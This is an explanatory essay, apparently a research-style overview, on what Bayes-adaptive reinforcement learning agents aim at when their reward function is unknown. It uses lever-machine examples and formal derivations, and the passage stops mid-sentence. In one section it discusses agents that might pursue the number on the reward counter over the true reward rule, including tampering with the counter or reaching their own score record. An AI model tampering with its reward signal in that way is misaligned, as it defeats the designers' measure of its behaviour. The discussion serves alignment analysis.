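# What a Bayes-Adaptive Agent Is Aiming At When Its Reward Function Is Unknown

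## Background: agents that must find out what is rewarded

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numbers that score its behaviour. In the textbook version, the designer picks one scoring rule and the agent trains only under that rule. A Bayes-adaptive agent enters an environment without knowing which scoring rule applies there. It infers the rule from experience while choosing actions that maximise its expected total score given the evidence so far. "Bayes" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in.

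When a single fixed rule determines reward, the obvious first guess is that the agent is aiming at whatever the rule scores highly. That guess may be wrong, but it names a possible goal. A Bayes-adaptive agent may head for red doors in one environment and avoid them in the next without any change to its program, so red doors cannot be its goal in general. "Get whatever this environment rewards" fits its behaviour in both environments, but it is much less clear whether that phrase names a goal.

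### The vocabulary

The examples use a machine with two levers. One lever pays out on nine pulls in ten and the other on one in ten, and nothing on the outside shows which is which. Researchers call such problems bandits, after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.

| Term | Meaning | On the two-lever machine |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What the agent acts on and observes | The machine and its payout counter |
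| Action | One of the options open to the agent at a step | Pull the left lever |
| Policy | A rule for choosing actions, given what the agent has observed | "Stay with a lever until it fails twice, then change" |
| Reward function | The rule that assigns a number to what happens in the environment | A pull on the left is worth 0.9 on average, a pull on the right 0.1 |
| Reward signal | The number the agent actually receives or observes | The 1 or 0 on the counter after a pull |
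| Return | The sum of rewards over a stated horizon, with later rewards possibly discounted | Seven payouts in ten pulls: a return of 7 |
| Latent variable | A quantity that affects what the agent observes but that it cannot observe | Which lever is the good one |
| Prior | The probabilities of the possible reward functions before any evidence | 50% that left is the good lever |
| Posterior | The same probabilities after evidence | 90% that left is the good lever, after one payout from it |

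The 90% comes from Bayes' rule. A pull on the left lever is rewarded with probability 0.9 if left is the good lever and 0.1 if it is the bad one. If the agent starts at even odds, one reward raises the odds that left is the good lever to nine to one. If the next pull on left gave no reward, the odds would return to even.

The reward function is the rule that scores each pull, and the reward signal is the number on the counter. On a sound machine the two always match, but a counter with a stuck digit can show 1 after a pull that the rule scores 0. In the experiments described below, a simulator produces both, and they agree in every case.

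### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics is older than the software. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *On Adaptive Control Processes*, applied dynamic programming, a technique that breaks a long decision problem into single steps, to control devices that improve with experience. In a RAND paper of the same year, Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, treated a case in which the controller knows its own objective only in part. At MIT, Edward Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, put probability distributions directly on the rewards and revised them by Bayes' rule as observations arrived. J. J. Martin's 1967 book on Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains became a standard reference for the general theory, and Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral dissertation, used the name that has stuck: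 the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the usual formal model of an environment. It lists the possible states and actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.)

Much of this tradition took the reward function as given. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, first present Duff's model for an agent that knows what is rewarded and has to learn only how its actions change the world, and later extend it to unknown rewards. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, likewise treat the dynamics as the latent variable. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, place a prior over both the dynamics and the reward function. This matters for the question of goals because an agent that knows its reward function is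 unsure only about means, while one that doesn't is also unsure what counts as success.

Such problems can be solved exactly only in tiny cases, because the agent has to plan over every state of the world combined with every set of beliefs it might come to hold there. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the number of these combinations grows as the number of states raised to the power of the number of steps, so ten states and ten steps give ten billion.

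### How meta-training produces an agent that adapts

Two groups avoided the planning problem by having a network learn the adaptive behaviour from examples. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method, which is now a standard form of meta-training.

The designer begins with a large family of tasks, say two-lever machines with different payout rates, and draws one at random. A recurrent neural network then acts in that task for a fixed period. Some of the network's internal activity carries over from each step to the next, which gives it a working memory. At every step it receives its latest observation, its previous action and the reward that action brought. When the period ends, the designer wipes the memory and draws another task. Over many thousands of tasks, an ordinary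 reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs, to raise the average total reward per task. The designer then freezes the weights. If the network still improves within a new task, the improvement must come from its memory.

So learning happens at two speeds. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the slow adjustment of weights the outer loop and the fast adaptation within a task the inner loop. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, points out that the training objective contains no term for exploration. The network learns to explore because finding out early what is rewarded lets it collect more reward later in the same task.

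Averaging over tasks produces something like Bayesian inference because the network must respond in the same way to cases it cannot tell apart. Take a thousand training periods on the two-lever machine, with the good lever on the left in half of them, and suppose the network starts each one by pulling left. That first pull pays out in about 450 of the 500 periods where left is good and about 50 of the 500 where right is good. The network has seen the same thing in all the periods that paid out, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way. The response that earns the most across this group is the one that suits a 90% chance of left being good, which is exactly the posterior worked out above. The training data already contain the cases in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes, so nobody has to program the rule into the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove this in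 general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, where they write that such agents "behave as if" they had a probabilistic model.

The recipe works well on small problems. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-lever machines, with 100 pulls on each, then tested it on 300 new ones with learning switched off. It did better than Thompson sampling, a common method that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true, and somewhat worse than Gittins indices, the benchmark from exact Bayesian calculation. Duan and colleagues found that their network did about as well as an approximate Gittins method on ten levers and 100 pulls (83.5 payouts against 82.8, where random pulling earned 49.9). On 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network did worse, with 438.9 payouts against 463.7. A network of the same design closed that gap when trained to imitate the Gittins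 method, so the shortfall came from the outer training algorithm and not from the network's capacity. Calling trained agents "Bayes-adaptive" is therefore an idealisation, though a fairly good one on tasks like these.

When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance. The network still depends on the reward signal during a task, even after training has ended. It also depends on the tasks it trained on, because these act as its prior. It did worse on machines with unrelated payout rates after training on machines whose two rates always summed to one. Beck and colleagues list adapting to tasks outside the training family as an open problem for this kind of agent.

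### The swapped levers

Two networks illustrate the contrast with ordinary training. The first has no memory and no input, and outputs a choice of lever. A designer trains it on a machine where left is the good lever, and it learns to pull left. The designer then stops the training and swaps the payoffs. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely because outcomes can no longer affect its choice. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns the old lever and learns the new one, but after another swap it needs about as much training again.

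The second network is recurrent, receives its own history of rewards, and has trained on machines whose payoffs sometimes swap partway through. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few more times before switching, even though its weights are frozen. This is roughly the delay expected under Bayes' rule. Suppose the network's past rewards justify 99% confidence that the left lever is better. Each failure on that lever divides the odds by nine, so they fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, then to about 1.2 to 1, and after the third failure to about 1 to 7, which favors the other lever.

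The recurrent network needed varied training as well as memory. If the good lever had always been on the left during training, using its memory would not have earned the network any more reward, and it would probably have kept pulling left like the first one. Ortega and colleagues describe the same effect with mazes. An agent learns how to explore a new maze by training on many, since training on a single maze teaches it the way through that maze.

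Wang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the lever thought experiment. In their "restless" bandits, the payout rates jumped during a task, rarely in some tasks and often in others, and the frozen network could tell which kind of task it faced only from the sequence of rewards. It beat the standard methods they compared it with, including a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. It also adjusted how much weight it gave recent results, reacting faster where the payoffs were less stable.

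Another of their experiments bears more directly on goals. On each trial the network was shown two photographs and had to turn towards one of them. Throughout a task, one photograph was worth 1 point and the other −1. All the photographs used at test were new, so training cannot have given the network a preference for any of them. The successful networks still chose the rewarded photograph from the second trial onwards, whichever one they had picked first. Even with the best settings and the better of two designs, only 43% of training runs reached top performance.

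### What the second network might be aiming at

The first network has a habit of pulling the left lever, which past rewards shaped but reward no longer affects. The second network has no fixed tendency to pull either lever, and its choices change when the rewarded lever changes.

Philosophers distinguish terminal goals, which are pursued for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are pursued as a means to something else. For someone saving money to buy a house, saving is an instrumental goal, and they would drop it if they were given the house. For the second network, pulling a particular lever is at most an instrumental goal. There are at least three interpretations of what further goal, if any, it serves.

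On the *signal reading*, the goal is a high reward signal, however that comes about. The network pulls the good lever because doing so puts 1s on the counter.

On the *latent-function reading*, the goal is to satisfy the environment's true reward function, and the network uses the signal from the counter only as evidence about what that function is.

On the *summary reading*, "maximises expected return under a posterior" is a compact and accurate description of what the network does, but it doesn't imply that the network has a terminal goal. Few people would say that a rule such as "change levers after three failures in a row" wants anything, even though it would produce many of the same pulls.

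A related dispute is about whether trained agents optimise reward at all, and it usually concerns agents like the first network as much as agents like the second.

When the machine works properly, the readings predict the same pulls, so good performance is little evidence for which of them is right. They predict different behavior when the counter fails or the agent can tamper with it, which is why the distinction matters for safety. Suppose the counter goes dark but the machine keeps rewarding pulls by the same rule. An agent that cares about satisfying the rule still has reason to pull the lever it believes is good, while an agent that cares about the number on the counter no longer has a reason to prefer either lever. Now suppose the counter is faulty and shows 1 after every pull of the bad lever. An agent that pursues the number will pull that lever even after it learns of the fault,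 but an agent that pursues the rule will stop once it has good evidence that the counter is wrong. If a third lever lets the agent set the counter by hand, only the agent that pursues the number has a motive to use it.

Each of these has a counterpart outside the laboratory. Scores often stop when training does, scoring software has bugs, and an agent with wide access to a computer system may be able to reach the record of its own score. Under the summary reading, the network has no goal from which to derive the predictions above. What it does with a dark counter or a third lever then depends on the responses that training happened to leave in its weights, and a designer would have to test that particular network to find out.

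## The objective written out

The signal, latent-function and summary readings all start from the phrase "maximises expected return under a posterior". Written as a formula, it has four parts: what the agent believes, the states it plans over, the score of each step and the sum of those scores. Researchers write that sum in three ways that always give the same number, but each makes a different reading look like the obvious one.

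In a simple example, an agent has three pulls on a machine with three levers. Under reward function A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under reward function B, these rewards are swapped. The third lever is safe and gives 0.6 under both. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to each function and sees the reward after each pull.

### Beliefs and hyperstates

Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action there and $r_{t+1}$ the reward that follows. The transition function $T$ gives the probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each next state. The reward function $R$ gives the reward for each state and action. Where payouts are random, $R(s,a)$ stands for the average payout. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far: $s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1$ and so on up to $s_t$. Zintgraf and colleagues define the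 agent's belief as the posterior over both unknowns:

$$b_t(R,T) = p(R,T \mid h_t)$$

At the start, before any evidence, this is the prior $b_0$. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate pair $(R,T)$ by the probability which that pair gave to the latest observation:

$$b_{t+1}(R,T) \propto b_t(R,T) \cdot T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \cdot p(r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, R)$$

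The sign $\propto$ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. There is no factor for the agent's choice of action because the agent made that choice from the history alone, so it gives no further evidence about $R$. On the three-lever machine, a payout of 1 from the left lever multiplies the probability of A by 1 and that of B by 0, so the agent becomes certain of A.

A *hyperstate* $s^+_t = (s_t, b_t)$ combines the physical state $s_t$ with the belief $b_t$. The lever machine's physical state never changes, so its hyperstates differ only in the belief ("even odds", "certain of A" or "certain of B") and the number of pulls left. Guez and colleagues use the whole history in place of the belief. The history is bulkier but determines the belief, and they point out that counts of past transitions can often replace the history. According to *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning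 via Information Space Reachability* (2026), some deterministic policy that depends only on the hyperstate is optimal.

The agent also needs the probabilities of moving from one hyperstate to another. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) splits each move into three stages. First, under the current belief, each possible next state $s'$ has probability $\mathbb{E}_{b_t}[T(s' \mid s_t, a_t)]$, where $\mathbb{E}_{b}$ is the average over the candidate pairs, weighted by the belief $b$. Second, observing the state updates $b_t$ to an intermediate belief, and an average weighted by that belief gives the probability of each reward. Third, observing the reward determines the new belief by Bayes' rule. Multiplying the two probabilities and summing over the possible rewards gives the transition function on hyperstates, $T^+$.

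From even odds, pulling the left lever makes the agent certain of A or certain of B, each with probability one half. Pulling the safe lever leaves the odds even. The agent can work this out before pulling any lever. It does not know which reward function holds, but it knows exactly how likely it is to arrive at each belief, so it can treat an unknown environment as a known decision problem.

### What a single step scores

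The known decision problem still needs a reward function, and the natural candidate is the reward the agent expects given what it believes. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, average over the belief held before the step:

$$R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{b_t}[R(s_t, a_t)]$$

Zintgraf and colleagues average over the belief held after the transition, $\mathbb{E}_{b_{t+1}}[R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]$. The same pull can have a different expected reward under the two definitions. On the earlier two-lever machine, with payout rates of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that starts from even odds and pulls the left lever first gets a payout half the time.

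| How to score the first pull on the left | If it pays | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the belief before the pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By the belief after the pull | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| By the number on the counter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The posterior after a payout is 90%, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The averages agree because a Bayesian agent's expected posterior equals its current one. If it expected to be more confident in A after the next pull, it would already have reason to be more confident now. So the choice between the two definitions makes no difference to an agent that maximises an average.

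When the agent knows the reward function, as in the first model of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the score is $R(s,a)$ and does not depend on the belief. When the reward function is unknown, the same pull on the left in the same physical state scores 0.5 at even odds and 1 when the agent is certain of A. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the belief updates on the reward from the real environment, not on this averaged score. In the example, the agent never receives a payout of 0.5, even though the pull scores 0.5 at even odds.

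### The sum, in three forms

The objective adds these scores over time:

$$J^+(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t)\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ picks an action for each hyperstate. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. The horizon $H^+$ is the number of steps whose rewards are included. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states, transitions between hyperstates and any randomness in the policy, with the belief starting at the prior $b_0$. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes $J^+$.

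Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish $H^+$ from the length $H$ of a single episode, after which the environment returns to its starting position. If the agent keeps its memory through four episodes of 15 steps in the same task, $H^+$ is 60, and something learned in the first episode can increase the reward in the fourth. For the three-lever machine, $H^+$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 1.

This is the *hyperstate form* of the objective. To get the other two, imagine a very large number of runs. In each one, chance draws a task $M$, meaning one pair $(R,T)$, with its prior probability $p(M)$, and the agent follows $\pi$ until the horizon. Adding up the numbers on the counter in each run and averaging over all the runs gives the *received-reward form*:

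$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

Now sort the runs by task. Within task $M$, the rewards that follow action $a$ in state $s$ average out at $R_M(s,a)$, the value that the task's own reward function assigns. The average within that pile is therefore the return $J_M(\pi)$ as the task itself scores it, and weighting each pile by its share of the runs gives the *task-average form*:

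$$\sum_M p(M)\, J_M(\pi), \qquad J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t R_M(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

We can also group the same runs at each step by history. Among the runs that share the history $h_t$, the tasks appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so the next reward averages $\mathbb{E}_{b_t}[R(s_t,a_t)]$. This average is $R^+$, and summing over steps gives the hyperstate form. Grouping the runs doesn't change their overall average, so the three forms are equal for every policy and therefore rank all policies alike. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the hyperstate and task-average forms are equal, and You and Kurniawati write $J^+$ directly as a sum of received rewards.

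On the three-lever machine, the policy "pull left, stay if it pays, otherwise move to the right lever" collects 1, 1, 1 under A and 0, 1, 1 under B. The received-reward form averages the counter totals of 3 and 2 to get 2.5. The task-average form scores the policy 3 by A's standard and 2 by B's, which also averages to 2.5. The hyperstate form scores the first pull at 0.5 and the other two at 1 each, for a total of 2.5 in every run.

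The task-average form suits the latent-function reading because it scores the agent in each possible task with that task's own reward function, and the counter does not appear in it. The received-reward form sums only the signal $r$, which is the agent's aim under the signal reading.

The hyperstate form is harder to interpret, but it seems more natural to regard its reward function, $R^+$, as bookkeeping that turns a hard problem into a standard one, which fits the summary reading. The prior settles this single function before the first step, and it is the same in every task, so it appears to give the agent a constant target. But $R^+$ would be an odd thing to want, because it assigns a higher reward to a pull on the left lever the more firmly the agent believes in A. Someone who literally cared about $R^+$ would therefore have a reason to welcome unfounded confidence. A Bayesian agent cannot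 exploit this, since it can never expect its own updating to raise its estimate of a given pull.

We cannot choose between these readings by algebra alone while the forms agree. Their agreement assumes that the rewards on the counter average out to what the task's reward function assigns, an assumption we made when we sorted the runs by task. If the counter is faulty, the received-reward form and the task-average form are different objectives.

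### Three levers, three pulls

Finding the best policy means working backwards from the last pull. Let $V_n(b)$ be the highest expected total with $n$ pulls left and belief $b$. Then

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \left( R^+(b,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{n-1}(b')] \right)$$

where $b'$ is the belief after the pull. An agent that knows which function holds gets 1 from every remaining pull. At even odds it has to choose between the safe lever, which pays 0.6 and teaches it nothing, and a risky lever, which pays 0.5 on average and settles the question.

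| Pulls left at even odds | Safe lever now, best choice later | Left or right now, best choice later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

With three pulls, exploring first is best and earns 2.5. Taking the safe lever every time earns 1.8, and taking it once before exploring earns 2.1. With a single pull, the safe lever is better, earning 0.6 compared with 0.5 for exploring. An agent that knew the reward function from the start would earn 3 over three pulls, 0.5 more than the best an agent without that knowledge can do. Guez and colleagues observe that an agent with full knowledge always does at least as well as one without it, and that the gap closes if, for example, the prior already puts all its weight on the truth.

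In the single-pull case, the safe lever is not the best choice under either A or B, because under each function some other lever gives a reward of 1. So the agent is choosing the action that does best on average across all the hypotheses it still considers plausible, rather than the best action under the hypothesis it favours. The chosen action can be second-best under every one of those hypotheses.

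Lidayan and colleagues give an example with the same structure and a longer future. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 units of reward per meal. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of yielding 150 per meal and otherwise yields nothing, and each trip between the plants costs 5. The bush averages 15 per meal, less than the weed. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while trying the bush once and returning if it is bare is worth about 600. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, staying is worth 42 and exploring about 14, so the caterpillar should stay.

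The example also shows how the Bayes-optimal policy differs from an easily confused alternative, in which an agent averages the candidate reward functions into one and then plans as though its beliefs would never change. Lidayan and colleagues call this a certainty-equivalent algorithm. An agent using it assumes the bush will always give 15 per meal, values moving there at 280 and never leaves the weed. On the lever machine, it would choose the safe lever three times for 1.8. The Bayes-optimal agent uses the same averages to score each step, but it also plans for what it will do once it knows more.

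### What the formula leaves out

Knowledge adds nothing to $J^+$ unless it raises return. An agent with one pull takes the safe lever and never learns whether A or B held, and this does not lower $J^+$. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra return an optimal agent can get by having it, so information that cannot raise return has zero value. They also note that a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring before it has found the best policy for its environment, if it expects further exploration to lose more return than it gains.

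An agent with a separate reward for novelty behaves differently from a Bayes-optimal one. Lidayan and colleagues built a row of eight states with the only reward at the far end and, near the start, a "television" that flipped at random between two of the states. They gave a simple learning agent a bonus for every observation it failed to predict. When the bonus was large enough, the agent reliably stayed at the television and collected almost no real reward. A Bayes-optimal agent would ignore the television, because knowing what it shows next would not help the agent reach the far end.

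The objective also leaves out reward beyond the horizon $H^+$. If one of the levers wrecked the machine after the third pull, the totals would still be 2.5 and 1.8. Someone has to choose $H^+$, and the same agent can look indifferent to the future under one choice and far-sighted under another.

The formula also doesn't cover which task comes next. Tasks are drawn at random, so the prior $p(M)$ is a constant that no action can change. Suppose a fourth lever paid nothing but guaranteed that the next machine would be a high-paying one. Its value under $J^+$ would be 0, unless the designer set a horizon long enough to include that machine.

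These omissions apply to an agent that maximises only $J^+$. A trained network might still prefer novelty or easy tasks, if acting on that preference never reduced its reward during training.

### Agents with other objectives

Several other agents also fit the loose description "finds out what is rewarded and gets it". The one most like the Bayes-adaptive agent is posterior sampling, the general version of the Thompson sampling that Wang and colleagues used as a benchmark. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse a version in which the agent draws one environment from its beliefs at the start of each episode, follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends, and then updates its beliefs. They state that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

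When A and B are equally likely, a posterior sampler never pulls the safe lever, because that lever isn't the best choice under either one. It draws A and pulls left, or draws B and pulls right. With one pull, it earns 0.5 on average, while the safe lever would earn 0.6. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes more generally that the method can do poorly when time is short and a good but imperfect option is available. If the three pulls form one episode, the sampler also keeps its first guess for all three. It earns 3 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5, which is less than the safe lever would earn. If it draws again after every pull, it earns 2.5 on average, the same as the Bayes-optimal agent.

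Posterior sampling is inefficient in larger problems too. Zintgraf and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid with a goal hidden in one of several cells and gave it episodes of 15 steps. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode onwards it matches an agent that was told where the goal is. A posterior sampler picks a cell, walks straight to it and then picks another. It often crosses ground it has already searched, and it needed six episodes to reach the same performance.

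Posterior sampling remains popular because it takes little computation, solving one ordinary environment at a time, and because its losses are limited. Osband and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Guha and Munagala's result that, on two-lever machines, posterior sampling pulls the worse lever on average at most twice as often as the best possible policy does.

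A posterior sampler pursues one candidate reward function at a time. During an episode in which it has drawn A, it behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is to satisfy A. By contrast, a Bayes-optimal agent that assigns A and B equal probability pursues neither A nor B, and there may be no single candidate function that explains what it does.

A second group of agents keeps the beliefs but evaluates gambles differently. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, point out that a Bayes-optimal agent is *risk-neutral*, because it considers only the average return, not the spread. It is also *ambiguity-neutral*, because it treats a probability it has little basis for exactly like one it knows well. To model attitudes to risk, they value an option at its average payoff plus $\beta$ times its variance, with $\beta$ below zero for an agent that dislikes risk. With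 two pulls left, exploring returns 2 or 1, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while pulling the safe lever twice returns a certain 1.2. An agent with $\beta$ below −1.2 therefore takes the safe lever both times.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use a different measure, the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. If that fraction is one half, exploring with two pulls left is worth only 1, and the safe lever is again the better choice. They prove that maximising this measure is equivalent to maximising ordinary expected return against an adversary who can shift probability towards bad outcomes, both in the prior and within each environment. With a fraction of one half, the adversary can at most double the probability of any course of events. On the lever machine, that is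 enough to make the agent's first guess certain to be wrong. Caution can therefore come from a more pessimistic prior as easily as from an aversion to risk.

To model ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the agent hold several priors and value each action by the least favourable one. Suppose one prior gives A a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. A first pull on either risky lever is then worth 0.1 in the worst case, and exploring with two pulls left is worth 1.1, just below the safe option's 1.2.

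| Agent at even odds | First lever with one pull left | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Safe | Left or right | Left or right |
| Certainty-equivalent | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Posterior sampling | Left or right | Left or right | Left or right |
| Risk-averse (worst half of outcomes) | Safe | Safe | Left or right |
| Ambiguity-averse (priors of 10% and 90%) | Safe | Safe | Left or right |

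All five agents learn from rewards and favour levers they have reason to think are good. "Get whatever this environment rewards" is therefore too vague to pick out the Bayes-optimal agent, and attributing $J^+$ to a system requires cases like the two-pull one, where the agents choose differently. The standard training recipe leads towards the neutral agent because it optimises average reward. Grau-Moya and colleagues also obtained agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity by changing the agents' training experience.

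The three forms are also equal only on average. With two pulls left, exploring yields a total of 2 or 1, both on the counter and under the true reward function. The hyperstate form scores each pull by the belief held before it, which gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 in every run. This score doesn't reflect the risk, so a risk-averse agent using that form would explore. Rigter and colleagues don't face this problem, because their agent knows its reward function and is uncertain only about how the environment behaves.

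## When uncertainty about reward changes the best action

Suppose someone covers the counter on the three-lever machine, so that pulls still earn rewards but the agent never sees them. The agent is as unsure about the reward function as before, but the uncertainty no longer gives it any reason to explore. Its best policy is now the one that an agent with a single, fully known reward function would follow. (Here and below, a reward counts towards the return whether or not the agent sees it.)

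### The collapse to an average

That single function is the average of the candidates, weighted by the prior:

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_R p(R)\,R(s,a)$$

The result needs two conditions. The agent must know the transition function, and nothing it observes may bear on which reward function holds. Under any policy $\pi$, the sequence of states and actions then has the same distribution whichever candidate is true. The next state doesn't depend on $R$, and neither do the agent's choices, because they depend only on what it has observed. The expectation in the task-average form is therefore the same for every $R$, and the sum over $R$ can move inside it:

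$$\sum_R p(R)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the objective of an agent that knows its reward function is $\bar R$. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. If the agent can see its rewards, its choices can depend on which candidate reward function is the true one. The expectation on the left can then change with $R$, so the step fails.

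Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a version of this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for programs that infer a reward function by watching an expert. Their proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, with weights that depend on how often and how soon the policy visits that state. Averaging the policy's value over the possible reward functions therefore gives the same result as calculating its value from the average rewards.

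They also make a stronger claim, that the average-reward policy minimises the expected $p$-norm of the losses for any $p$, where a loss is how far the policy's value in a starting state falls below the best achievable there. This is true when the losses are added up ($p = 1$), but not when only the largest one counts ($p = \infty$). Suppose there are two starting rooms with two doors each, and reward functions A and B are equally likely. In the first room, door 1 loses 1 under A and door 2 loses 1.1 under B. In the second room, door 1 loses 1 under B and door 2 loses 1.1 under A. The average-reward policy picks door 1 in both rooms, so its largest loss is 1 under either reward function. Picking door 1 in the first room and door 2 in the second makes the largest loss 1.1 under A and 0 under B, which averages 0.55. This problem doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected return.

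*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the result to a robot that serves a human and is unsure what the human wants. The robot first watches the human act, then works alone in a deployment phase with no further evidence. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Suppose it sees the human make two staples and concludes that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. It should then act as though $\theta$ were 1/6, the mean, and make 90 staples, worth 75 on average.

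If the human makes one of each and the robot concludes that $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the average value of $\theta$ is 1/2. The mixed batch is then best, with an expected reward of 50, against 45 for a batch of only one kind of item. But for two thirds of the values that $\theta$ might still have, a batch of one kind would be better.

Under the theorem, the robot should use the average $\theta$, which is the same as using the average reward function only if reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is in this example. If an option's reward were $\theta^2$ and every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 were equally likely, its average reward would be 1/3, but its reward at the average $\theta$ would be 1/4. A robot that followed the theorem literally would wrongly choose a certain reward of 0.3 over this option.

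The design is meant to make robots safer, because a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to find out. In the deployment phase, the robot is still uncertain but no longer has that reason, so it behaves just like a robot with a fixed reward function.

### The agent that seems to want "left"

On the three-lever machine at even odds, the average reward function gives 0.6 to the safe lever and 0.5 to each of the others. With the counter covered, three safe pulls earn 1.8 and three pulls on a guessed lever earn 1.5 on average, so the agent should pull the safe lever. The best average total was 2.5 with the counter visible. Seeing the first reward can therefore add up to 0.7, but only if the agent pulls a risky lever first.

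If the prior on A is 0.8, the average reward function gives 0.8 to left, 0.6 to safe and 0.2 to right. With the counter covered, the agent therefore pulls left three times, even if B is true and it earns nothing. Anyone watching would say the agent wants to pull left. If the prior on A were 0.3, they would say it wants to pull right.

| Prior on A | Best policy, counter covered | Total, covered | Total, visible | Worth of seeing rewards |
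|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe every time | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | Safe or left every time | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | Left every time | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Left every time | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Information is worth most at 0.6, where the agent is about to switch from the safe lever to the left one, rather than where the agent is least sure.

If the agent doesn't know the dynamics, it may still explore, but only to learn what its actions do. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes such an agent, which forms beliefs about reward from an expert's demonstrations and receives no rewards once deployed. In one test, there is gold worth 10 behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it. An agent that copies the expert without that knowledge opens a door at random and gets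 −45 on average before discounting. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1, so an agent that listens first earns 9 in total if it always hears correctly. The paper's agent does listen, although it uses the same average reward function throughout.

The expert never listened, so the demonstrations contained no evidence about the reward for listening, and the designers had to supply a prior for it. As they raised the assumed reward for listening towards the reward for finding the gold, the agent listened longer. When the two were equal, it never opened a door. Later experience could not correct this, because it contained no evidence about reward.

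Vuorio and colleagues assume that the reward function does not depend on the unknown dynamics. If a prior links the two, learning about one gives the agent evidence about the other. For example, an agent that believes rich bushes grow in damp soil learns something about reward by testing the soil.

### What evidence is worth

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of an agent's situation into two parts. Let $V^*(s_t,h_t)$ be the highest expected return from state $s_t$ onwards for an agent with history $h_t$, and let $h_0$ stand for having learned nothing yet. Then

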